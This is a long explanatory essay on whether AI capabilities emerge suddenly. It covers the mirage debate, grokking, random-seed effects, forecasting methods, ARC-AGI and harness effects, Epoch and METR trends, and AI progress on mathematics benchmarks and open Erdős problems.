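Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling at model sizes where accuracy was still at chance. But they did not think scoring was the whole explanation, because in a separate comparison, three tasks with written answers showed the same sharp rise under scores that give partial credit for similar wording. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that in their simulations two such scores, BLEU and ROUGE, fall sharply when the error rate per token rises only slightly. This seems a fair answer for BLEU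 and ROUGE, but it does not explain why the loss itself bends where accuracy starts to rise sharply, as Wei and colleagues found on the three of their six BIG-Bench tasks that call for a written answer.

### When the whole answer has to be right

People often need the whole answer to be correct. A bank transfer with nine correct digits out of ten goes to the wrong account, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. For these uses, exact match is the relevant score, and the sudden rise in it is a real change in what the model can be used for. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score depends on what people want.

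Their argument is therefore mostly about whether anyone could have predicted the rise. A forecaster who had tracked the accuracy per symbol would have had good warning. But the warning gets less precise as answers get longer. If an answer has 100 symbols, an accuracy of 98% per symbol gives a 13% chance of getting everything right, 99% gives 37%, and 99.9% gives 90%. A forecaster who is off by one percentage point per symbol can be badly wrong about how often the whole answer is right, which is what users care about.

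There is also evidence that some rises remain sharp on smooth scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues plotted scores against a model's loss on its training text instead of its size. They tested models on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, and scored them by accuracy, by the Brier score and by the probability they gave to the right option. All three scores began to improve only after the loss had fallen below a certain level. In the LaMDA result, by contrast, the Brier score removed the jump. The two groups used different models and tasks, so both could be right about their own cases.

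A smooth average can hide many abrupt changes. Schaeffer and colleagues mention one explanation, proposed by Eric Michaud and others, in which predicting text depends on many small, separate skills that a network either has or lacks. Larger networks learn more of these skills. Each new skill lowers the average loss only a little, so the loss falls smoothly, but a task that needs several particular skills becomes possible only when the network has learned all of them.

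*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports an earlier experiment with GPT-3 that showed a somewhat similar pattern. Researchers asked versions of the model who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The smallest gave the right names almost no probability. Larger versions answered with a president but favoured George Washington for both questions, and only the largest told the two questions apart. The loss on the correct answers still improved smoothly with size.

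The disagreement continues, even though GPT-3, Gopher, LaMDA and PaLM have been superseded and three-digit addition is no longer a serious test of a leading model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents emergent abilities as one of the most interesting results of scaling, then gives the mirage argument against them. Researchers now mostly follow small models throughout training, or train many copies of the same model and compare the results, rather than comparing one model of each size.

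### Sudden changes during training

The best-known sudden change within a single training run is delayed generalisation, or "grokking", which Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022. They trained a small network on half the entries in a table of division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock, and tested it on the rest. The network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 training steps, but showed almost no progress on the others for about 100,000 steps. It then improved rapidly on them and was nearly perfect after close to a million.

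Anyone who stopped the run at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the method used by a network that had learned modular addition in this way. They found that the parts needed for that method had been forming gradually inside the network, even while its accuracy on unseen problems was still poor.

Induction heads are a similar case in language models. An attention head is a part of a model that uses relevant earlier tokens to help predict the next one. An induction head is an attention head that finds the last time the current token occurred and predicts whatever followed it. If "Szilard" came after "Leo" earlier in a document, an induction head will raise the probability of "Szilard" the next time "Leo" appears. It usually relies on a head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, which records for each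 token what came just before it.

Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied how these heads form, also in 2022. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how much it gains from having read more. Early in training, this gain rose abruptly just as induction heads formed, and the overall loss curve showed a visible bump. One-layer models, which cannot form the usual pair of heads, did not show the change. The mirage argument doesn't easily explain this result, because the researchers measured loss, which has no cutoff and reflects every small improvement.

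More recent work has deliberately used continuous measurements to look for abrupt changes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) follows Schaeffer and colleagues' advice to examine what happens inside a model, and still reports discontinuous behaviour. As with grokking, though, the evidence comes from small models.

### The same model with different luck

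Laboratories usually train one model of each size because training is expensive. Each run depends on a random seed, a number that determines the model's initial settings and often the order of its data. To study how much the seed matters, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one that had not, with few in between.

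This can make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose successful runs score 90, failed runs score 5, and the chance of success rises from 30% to 50% to 70% as models get larger. The average score rises evenly from about 31 to 48 to 65. But a laboratory that trains one model of each size will see only a 5 or a 90 each time, and if it gets a 5 followed by a 90, it will report an emergent ability. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their own models, where the most common score jumped at a certain size while the share of successful runs rose gradually.

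They also found a real threshold. Models with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were. Among models with eight attention heads in each layer, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Someone with only one run of each size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous score based on loss, so the split is not just an effect of the scoring. They got a similar result with a real language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Training large models hundreds of times would have cost too much, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter version to random values. They did this 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions in the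 mixture, nearly all the copies scored close to zero. With 10% they split into two groups, and with more than 20% they all scored at or above chance. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored at or above chance with only 10%.

The ability was modest. The failed copies scored near zero on the four-option test, which is worse than guessing, because they did not answer in multiple-choice form at all. The successful copies had mostly learned to choose an option, and only some had recovered any of the knowledge the exam tests.

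*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) extends the finding to the course of training. Its experiments use five sizes of Pythia, a public family of language models, with ten seeds each. Abilities appeared sharply and at unpredictable times, when a model learned the attention patterns that a task needs. The largest model has 410 million parameters, less than a four-hundredth of GPT-3's count, and nobody has run ten seeds of a leading model to see whether the same holds.

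If it holds, then failing to find a dangerous ability in one smaller model is weak evidence that models of that size can't have it. If one in five models of that size has the ability, testing a single model misses it 80% of the time, and testing five misses it 33% of the time.

### Predicting a jump beforehand

Wei and colleagues knew of no way to predict which abilities would emerge. They sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by how scores changed with model size and found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. Arithmetic is the standard example of an emergent ability, but a relatively low share of the arithmetic tasks were emergent.

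*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Charlie Snell and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to estimate how good a future model must be before it can do a task from a few examples in its prompt. The method uses fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on examples of one task. A model that is too weak to do the task from a prompt may manage it after fine-tuning, so scores begin to rise at a smaller model size, and at a smaller size still when researchers use more examples. The researchers measure how far the rise moves with different numbers of examples, fit a curve, and extrapolate back to a model that has seen only the few examples in its prompt.

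In some cases Snell and colleagues could predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. That gives about a year's warning if a laboratory quadruples its compute every year. But the forecaster must already know which task to forecast and have examples to train on. The later work on random seeds also suggests that forecasters should not predict a single threshold. Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting both the chance that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs.

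Fine-tuning gives warning about the next model, while a newer approach gives warning during a training run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that were identical except for the seed and recorded when each formed its previous-token head. Models that formed this head earlier also tended to acquire induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The typical warning was 975 training steps, about 15% of the run. Size and compute could not have predicted these differences in timing, because they were the same for every model.

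Howe then tried to make the method fail, using an artificial language in which a previous-token head is useful even without induction. In all ten runs where the model could not develop induction, the head still formed and the method gave a false alarm. A stricter rule that also considered the rest of the mechanism gave no false alarms. Howe fixed the predictions before collecting the data, which makes the result more believable, but it comes from one researcher's preprint about small models.

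Like the speed of rockets in the 1940s, the previous-token head is a second thing to measure that changes before the first. Howe could use it because earlier researchers had worked out how induction heads form. Nobody has a comparable account of how a leading model learns to write working software or find a security flaw. Both methods also assume that later models will be trained in much the same way, so neither would have predicted a rise caused by a new training method. And a developer can apply them only to abilities that somebody has thought of. Ganguli and colleagues gave the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found that they could get it to discuss any subject with the right inputs.

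## Reasoning models and the ARC-AGI puzzles

Between 2020 and 2024 language models improved quickly on most tests, but they made hardly any progress on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model for much of 2024, scored 5%. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. o3 was a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

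### What the puzzles test

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids. One unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid, colouring every square correctly. In a simple example, the first grids have green lines on a black background. In the second grids, the black squares completely enclosed by green lines have turned yellow, but loops with a gap are still black inside.

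Most people find such puzzles easy. Two people who tried the private puzzles in the first set scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on a yearly contest to solve them.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the puzzles in 2019 and later co-founded the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the tests. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he described an ordinary language model as a store of small programs, learned from human writing, that the model retrieves and runs when prompted. With enough examples, the model can become very good at almost anything, but it cannot do a task that needs a program it has never seen. Chollet therefore gave the puzzles unfamiliar rules that require very little outside knowledge. The foundation bases its official scores on unpublished puzzles so that models cannot memorise the answers.

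GPT-3 scored 0% on the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4 scored close to 0%. The difficulty was specific to language models, since crude programs that tried one combination of simple operations after another had solved up to half the puzzles years earlier.

### How a model learns to reason

A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes, so if it has to answer at once, it must do all the work in very few steps. Writing out intermediate results first lets it split a hard problem into easier ones, because it can read those results back and use them. By 2022, researchers had found that simply prompting a model to show its working raised its scores. But people rarely publish their false starts, so ordinary training text has few examples of someone noticing a mistake and trying another way.

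Reinforcement learning gives a model practice at this. The model tries a task many times, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely, as in AlphaGo's games against itself. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 but published little about how it had trained it. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each problem the model writes a group of attempts, and a program checks the final answers. In the simplest case a right answer earns a reward *r* of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Each attempt *i* then gets the score

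$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{average reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the attempt's score is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.

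DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, without showing it any worked solutions. Its score on AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and it learned to write much longer answers. The method works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming.

A developer can also spend more at answer time by having the model attempt the same problem repeatedly. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts is right is

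$$1 - 0.95^{n}$$

which is about 26% for six attempts and almost 100% for a thousand. But the system still has to recognise the right answer. It can choose the most common one, which works if the wrong attempts disagree with each other. In an ARC puzzle it can also test a proposed rule on the example pairs. The gains shrink as the model works longer, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off.

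### The o3 preview

ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles at two settings:

| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

The second setting used 172 times as much compute and roughly halved the errors. The costs are estimates because OpenAI had not set a price for the preview. ARC Prize later recalculated them from the price of a related model. The programmer Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original cost estimate for a test on 400 public puzzles, which works out to about $17 per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

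AI Impacts' formula gives a rough size for the jump. OpenAI's ordinary models had gained 5 points in four years, or 1.25 a year, and GPT-4o was about seven months old. The lower of o3's two scores was therefore

$$\frac{75.7 - 5}{1.25} - 0.6 \approx 56 \text{ years ahead of trend}$$

Even a perfect score would have been only about 75 years ahead, so o3 could not have made what AI Impacts calls a large jump.

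The 56 years mostly reflect how badly ordinary language models had done. OpenAI's o1 had already scored much higher than GPT-4o. More importantly, ARC Prize reported that a combination of many programs from its contest, which each used little computing power, could now score 81% on the private puzzles. o3 was tested on a different set, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but it was probably not far ahead of the best existing programs of any kind. The advance was that a general language model could score this high.

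OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without that training when it published the scores. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that nobody could have got it by spending more compute on GPT-4. He concluded that "architecture is everything". He also speculated that o3 searched through many possible lines of reasoning, guided by a second model, somewhat as AlphaZero searches through moves. DeepSeek's results count against both ideas as general explanations of reasoning models. DeepSeek built R1 from an ordinary language model without changing its architecture, and reported little success with AlphaZero's kind of search. Chollet seems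 to be right that making the old models bigger was not enough, but what they needed was a new training method.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1-preview and a month after the o3 announcement, and let anyone download it. ARC Prize published an analysis of R1 on 29 January. R1 rivaled o1 but not the o3 preview, so DeepSeek had reproduced the method but not the ARC-AGI record. Chollet recalled that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had hinted at similar research in June 2023. The idea was probably within reach of several groups, as the neutron chain reaction was after physicists learned about fission.

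### From 3% to 92.5% on the second set

When ARC Prize announced o3's score, it was already preparing a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. It expected o3 to score under 30% even with a lot of compute, and a smart person to score over 95%. It tested the puzzles on members of the public with no special training, and kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved.

The best score was 3.0% in May 2025. By December, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize (2025), and by July 2026 the record was 92.5%. The best score rose by about 5 percentage points a month over the first seven months and 8 a month over the next seven. Progress was fast, but it came from a series of models rather than a single jump from failure to success.

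General models had also overtaken the specialised programs. In the 2025 contest, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, and the winner scored 24%. But the contest's programs had to be cheap, and the winner cost only $0.20 a puzzle.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, then plan how to reach the goal.

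The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level that a model completes, its score is

$$\left(\frac{\text{actions the human baseline needed}}{\text{actions the model needed}}\right)^{2}$$

with a maximum of 1. The baseline is the second-best of ten people playing the game for the first time. A model that needs three times as many actions gets 11% for the level, and one that needs twice as many gets 25%. Squaring makes improvement look more sudden, as exact-match scoring does for arithmetic.

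People solved every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of human play that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

At the release the best model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize's revised paper, a month later, put the best at 0.50%. The record then rose as follows, with every model in what ARC Prize calls its Standard harness:

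| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Anthropic | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July 2026 | Anthropic | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | 62.7% |

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra "a meaningful step change" in a comment on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. But the record had already been rising quickly, by about 7.4 percentage points a month between March and 24 July. At that rate it would have been near 40% when Astra came out, so Astra's 62.7% was about three months ahead of the trend. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto had projected the trend forward when the record was still 7.8% and concluded that models would master the test by the end of the year.

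### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

On the day of Astra's release, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a second score of 99.9%. The difference between the scores came from the harness, the software that controls a model's tools, its memory and how it receives each task during a test.

Memory matters in a game that can last hundreds of turns. In July OpenAI had investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn from only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part. When OpenAI changed the settings to keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it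 wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness manages memory in this way, while its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. ARC Prize tested Astra in both at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
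| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the better memory, extra reasoning hardly changed the score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. Astra probably struggled in the Standard harness mainly because it lost track of what it had learned, not because it could not work out the games.

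Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did too. Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from a different one, so the gap includes the effect of changing the harness as well as the difference between the models. With the Standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

A harness can also include human knowledge of the games, which leaves the model less to work out. In April 2026 ARC Prize built as much of this knowledge as it could into one harness and scored 95.3% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The Decoder describes another test, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had written a harness by hand and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

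In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but accepted general settings available to every customer. By that standard, the 99.9% is a fair result. It is a better guide than the 62.7% to what people can do with Astra, though the 62.7% better reflects how much Astra improved on earlier models.

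ARC Prize, which designed the test, had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even after they could solve the games. It made this forecast after seeing the models then available. Less than six months later, Astra at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter needed fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels.

### Scores since September 2026

ARC Prize's *Results* lists models up to 20 November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2, dated 17 November, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Also on ARC-AGI-3, Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 97.46% on 13 October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 97.72% on 9 November, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 99.09% on 10 November. The list does not give the harness used for each model, so these scores should not be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

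Nine models have ARC-AGI-3 scores dated between 7 October and 17 November. Four scored above 97%, and the other five scored below 6%. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Different harnesses may explain some of this gap. The gap also fits ARC Prize's remark that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people.

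### Training aimed at the test

Developers can train for a test once they know its format. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public. Anthropic could have trained the model on similar games without seeing the hidden ones, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did. ARC Prize attributed the rise from 7.8% to 30.2% to better logical reasoning.

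Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private set of puzzle games, offers a partial check on the ARC-AGI-3 result. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and its score of 43.4 was statistically tied with those of two other models. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move in a game built from common mechanics, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, but says he cannot tell from his test what data Anthropic used.

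So the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores probably overstates how much the models improved at unfamiliar tasks in general. Chollet wanted a test that models could not beat through practice, but a developer that can generate thousands of similar games may make this kind of task familiar to its models.

### Whether AI as a whole jumped

A broader measure is harder to train for. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that a model with capability *C* will score about

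$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(C - D)}}$$

on a benchmark with difficulty *D*, where *s* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the published scores. Models that never took the same test can then go on one scale, as long as other tests connect them.

The record on this index rose from 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 in June 2024, or about 3.3 points a year. In September 2024 o1-preview reached 135.9. It had gained 5.9 points in just under a quarter of a year, so it was

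$$\frac{135.9 - 130.0}{3.3} - 0.2 \approx 1.6 \text{ years ahead of trend}$$

This earlier trend rests on two records fifteen months apart, and a different trend gives a very different answer. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. That implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. o1-preview was half a year ahead of the earlier rate and about two months ahead of the later one. On any of these trends, the first reasoning model fell far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

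The faster progress after o1-preview mattered more than the initial jump. Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. If o1-preview had been a one-time jump and progress had then returned to 8 points a year, the record would have been about 152 by then, and at 3.3 points a year it would have been about 142. Instead, the index kept rising fairly steadily, by 14 points a year since September 2024 according to Epoch's more recent estimate. By September 2026 the record was about nine years ahead of the slow trend of 2023–24, although no single model had been nearly that far ahead of the one before.

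Reasoning models are an obvious explanation for the faster rate, and jumps in other technologies have often come with such a change. The dates don't quite match, because Epoch places the acceleration five months before o1-preview, but that date depends on a handful of models and could easily be off by a few months. Developers were also spending more and improving their training data, and the index cannot separate these causes.

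METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and later estimates by others put the doubling time at about four months. METR's measurements therefore agree with Epoch's that progress has been faster since 2024. They can't confirm that this faster pace continued steadily through 2026, because METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring lengths above 16 hours, and the best models had reached that limit by May.

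The evidence fits a new growth rate better than a jump. Targeted training can still inflate both measures, because a laboratory can train for many benchmarks at once. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can score, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks. A model may therefore improve more slowly than either measure suggests at work that takes human judgement to assess.

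## Mathematics: missed forecasts and open problems solved by machines

People wrote down forecasts with probabilities for mathematics before the results came in, which they mostly had not done for Go. The best-known forecasts were too cautious. Then, in 2026, AI systems solved problems that had been open for decades, some in less than a day.

### The MATH forecasts of 2021

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his colleagues published MATH, a benchmark of problems from American high-school contests. The best language models solved about 7% of them, and an Olympiad gold medallist about 90%. According to *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022), he commissioned forecasters that year to predict progress on MATH and other benchmarks. They expected a best score on MATH of about 13% in June 2022 and 52% in June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasts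 were so high, and doubted that his own range would have included 50%.

On 30 June 2022, the date of the first forecasts' deadline, Google announced that its model Minerva had scored 50.3%. The forecasters had given almost no probability to a score that high by then, and had expected roughly that level in 2025.

The best published score before Minerva was about 7%, so if the forecasts had been due a day earlier, 13% would have looked slightly optimistic. Minerva's announcement alone made that forecast very wrong, and anyone who had checked the forecasts only against published scores would have had no warning.

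Minerva was a jump relative to the forecasts, but hardly a breakthrough. Google further trained a large existing model on scientific papers and web pages that contained mathematics, and prompted it to write out its working. To score 50.3%, the model attempted each problem many times and submitted its most common answer. With one attempt per problem, it scored about 34%, still far above the forecast.

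The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, where they expected 57% and the best model scored 68%. They did better on two image and video recognition benchmarks, where the results fell toward the edges of their forecasts but within the range they had considered possible. In his second review, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt writes that he and other experts he had talked to had also underestimated progress. This evidence is anecdotal, since nobody had collected the experts' predictions beforehand. The gap kept growing on MATH, where an 80% score had seemed likely around 2028, but OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% in September 2024.

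### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for the world's best school pupils, who have to write full proofs for six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. In late 2021 two researchers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued over whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025. Christiano expects AI to transform the world fairly gradually, while Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, expects a more sudden change. The forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of gold at about 8%. Yudkowsky doubled that to at least 16%, and Christiano settled on 8%.

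In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano restated the predictions so that both men could be held to them. He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem of any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. He usually counted problem 6 as the hardest, depending on the subjects of problems 3 and 6.

In 2024 systems from Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold. They solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-level result. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Two days later Google DeepMind announced a gold-level result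 of its own, graded by the contest's markers. Each company's system solved five of the six problems.

Yudkowsky won, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. The odds that he is the better forecaster change by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{gold} \mid \text{Yudkowsky's view})}{P(\text{gold} \mid \text{Christiano's view})} = \frac{0.16}{0.08} = 2$$

Both men had thought gold unlikely, but someone who had considered them equally good forecasters should now give Yudkowsky a 67% chance of being the better one. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted toward Christiano by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, raising his chance to only 52%. It would take about seven independent results like this one to bring the odds to 100 to 1.

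Christiano's other prediction held up. Both systems failed problem 6 in 2025, the hardest under his definition. DeepMind had solved problem 6 in 2024, but under his exception for that year's subjects, the hardest was problem 3, which DeepMind did not solve.

The bet was about a date, so it is weak evidence about their wider dispute over whether powerful AI will come suddenly. Christiano had said in advance that an AI gold would raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, so he treated it as evidence that powerful AI would come sooner. The Olympiad results, silver one year and gold the next, look more like fast, steady progress than a leap from nothing.

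### FrontierMath Tier 4

By Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. Epoch had meanwhile commissioned FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems whose answers a program can check. The hardest group, Tier 4, came out in July 2025 and consists of research-level problems. The best scores rose as follows:

| Date | Problem set | Best score |
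|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Original | about 5% |
| October 2025 | Original | 13% |
| May 2026 | Original | 48% |
| June 2026 | Corrected | about 88% |
| September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

The rise between May and June comes partly from the new problem set. In June, Epoch corrected 135 problems across all tiers and removed twelve, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company's blog that is also the source of the 88% figure. Scores rose for models in general, which suggests that some correct answers had been marked wrong because of errors in the old answer key.

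From July 2025 to May 2026 the record rose by about 4.3 percentage points a month. At that rate it would have been near 65% in September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Astra was seven or eight months ahead of the earlier trend, or less if we allow for the corrections.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* discloses that OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems and their solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20. Astra's near-perfect score means it must have solved most of those 20 too, so access alone can't explain the score.

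Luck also matters when scores are low. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs in 2025, but eight different problems in all.

### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

The problems in FrontierMath have known answers. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026) predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, so many new theorems had appeared that it declared the prediction wrong, though on a second look the case was more ambiguous.

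It is hard to calculate a success rate from announcements of new theorems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) calls them "a numerator without a denominator", because companies announce successes and not failures. In August, for example, OpenAI presented ten new results. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000. The estimate does not show how many other problems OpenAI tried, or what those attempts cost.

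Tom Adamczewski of Epoch and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, set out to measure what share of a set of open problems AI could solve. Bloom runs a website that catalogues the hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century. Bloom chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered especially difficult and interesting. If a person had solved any of them, the solution would have deserved a paper in a leading journal.

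A model had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof and rejects any that does not follow. Models worked alone, without internet access, and got one attempt at each problem. An attempt ended after 72 hours of work or $300 of spending.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. Astra's success rate was thus

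$$\frac{2}{68} \approx 2.9\%$$

and at $300 per attempt, a solution cost about 68 × $300 / 2 = $10,200. Astra actually had more money than that. OpenAI had not yet published its prices, so Epoch used those of an older model, which were about half as high. The failed attempts therefore ran to roughly $550 each. Astra also solved a third problem for $405, which did not count because it was over the limit.

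Epoch then let Astra try again with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, it solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 each. The three additional problems cost about $67,000 each, although part of that money was spent solving the first two again.

Each successful attempt took between 5 and 84 hours, so "solved in hours" is literally true of these five problems. But a reader who heard only about them would greatly overestimate Astra, which could not solve most of the problems on the list even in days. It made 172 further attempts on 56 of the unsolved problems, two to five on each, and all of them failed.

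Those failures do not show that Astra could not solve the problems. It solved two of its five problems in only one of three attempts. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all three attempts about 30% of the time. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also points out that the Lean requirement can add an enormous amount of work. When an OpenAI model settled another well-known Erdős problem in May 2026, its proof was 18 pages long in ordinary language, but the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long. Most of those lines proved an earlier theorem that the Lean library did not yet contain.

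The failures were also soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a release by OpenAI that month. Bloom had chosen the problems for their difficulty, and a quarter of them were solved within about two months. The 3% success rate was a fair measure of one model on one budget, but a poor predictor of how many problems would be solved that autumn.

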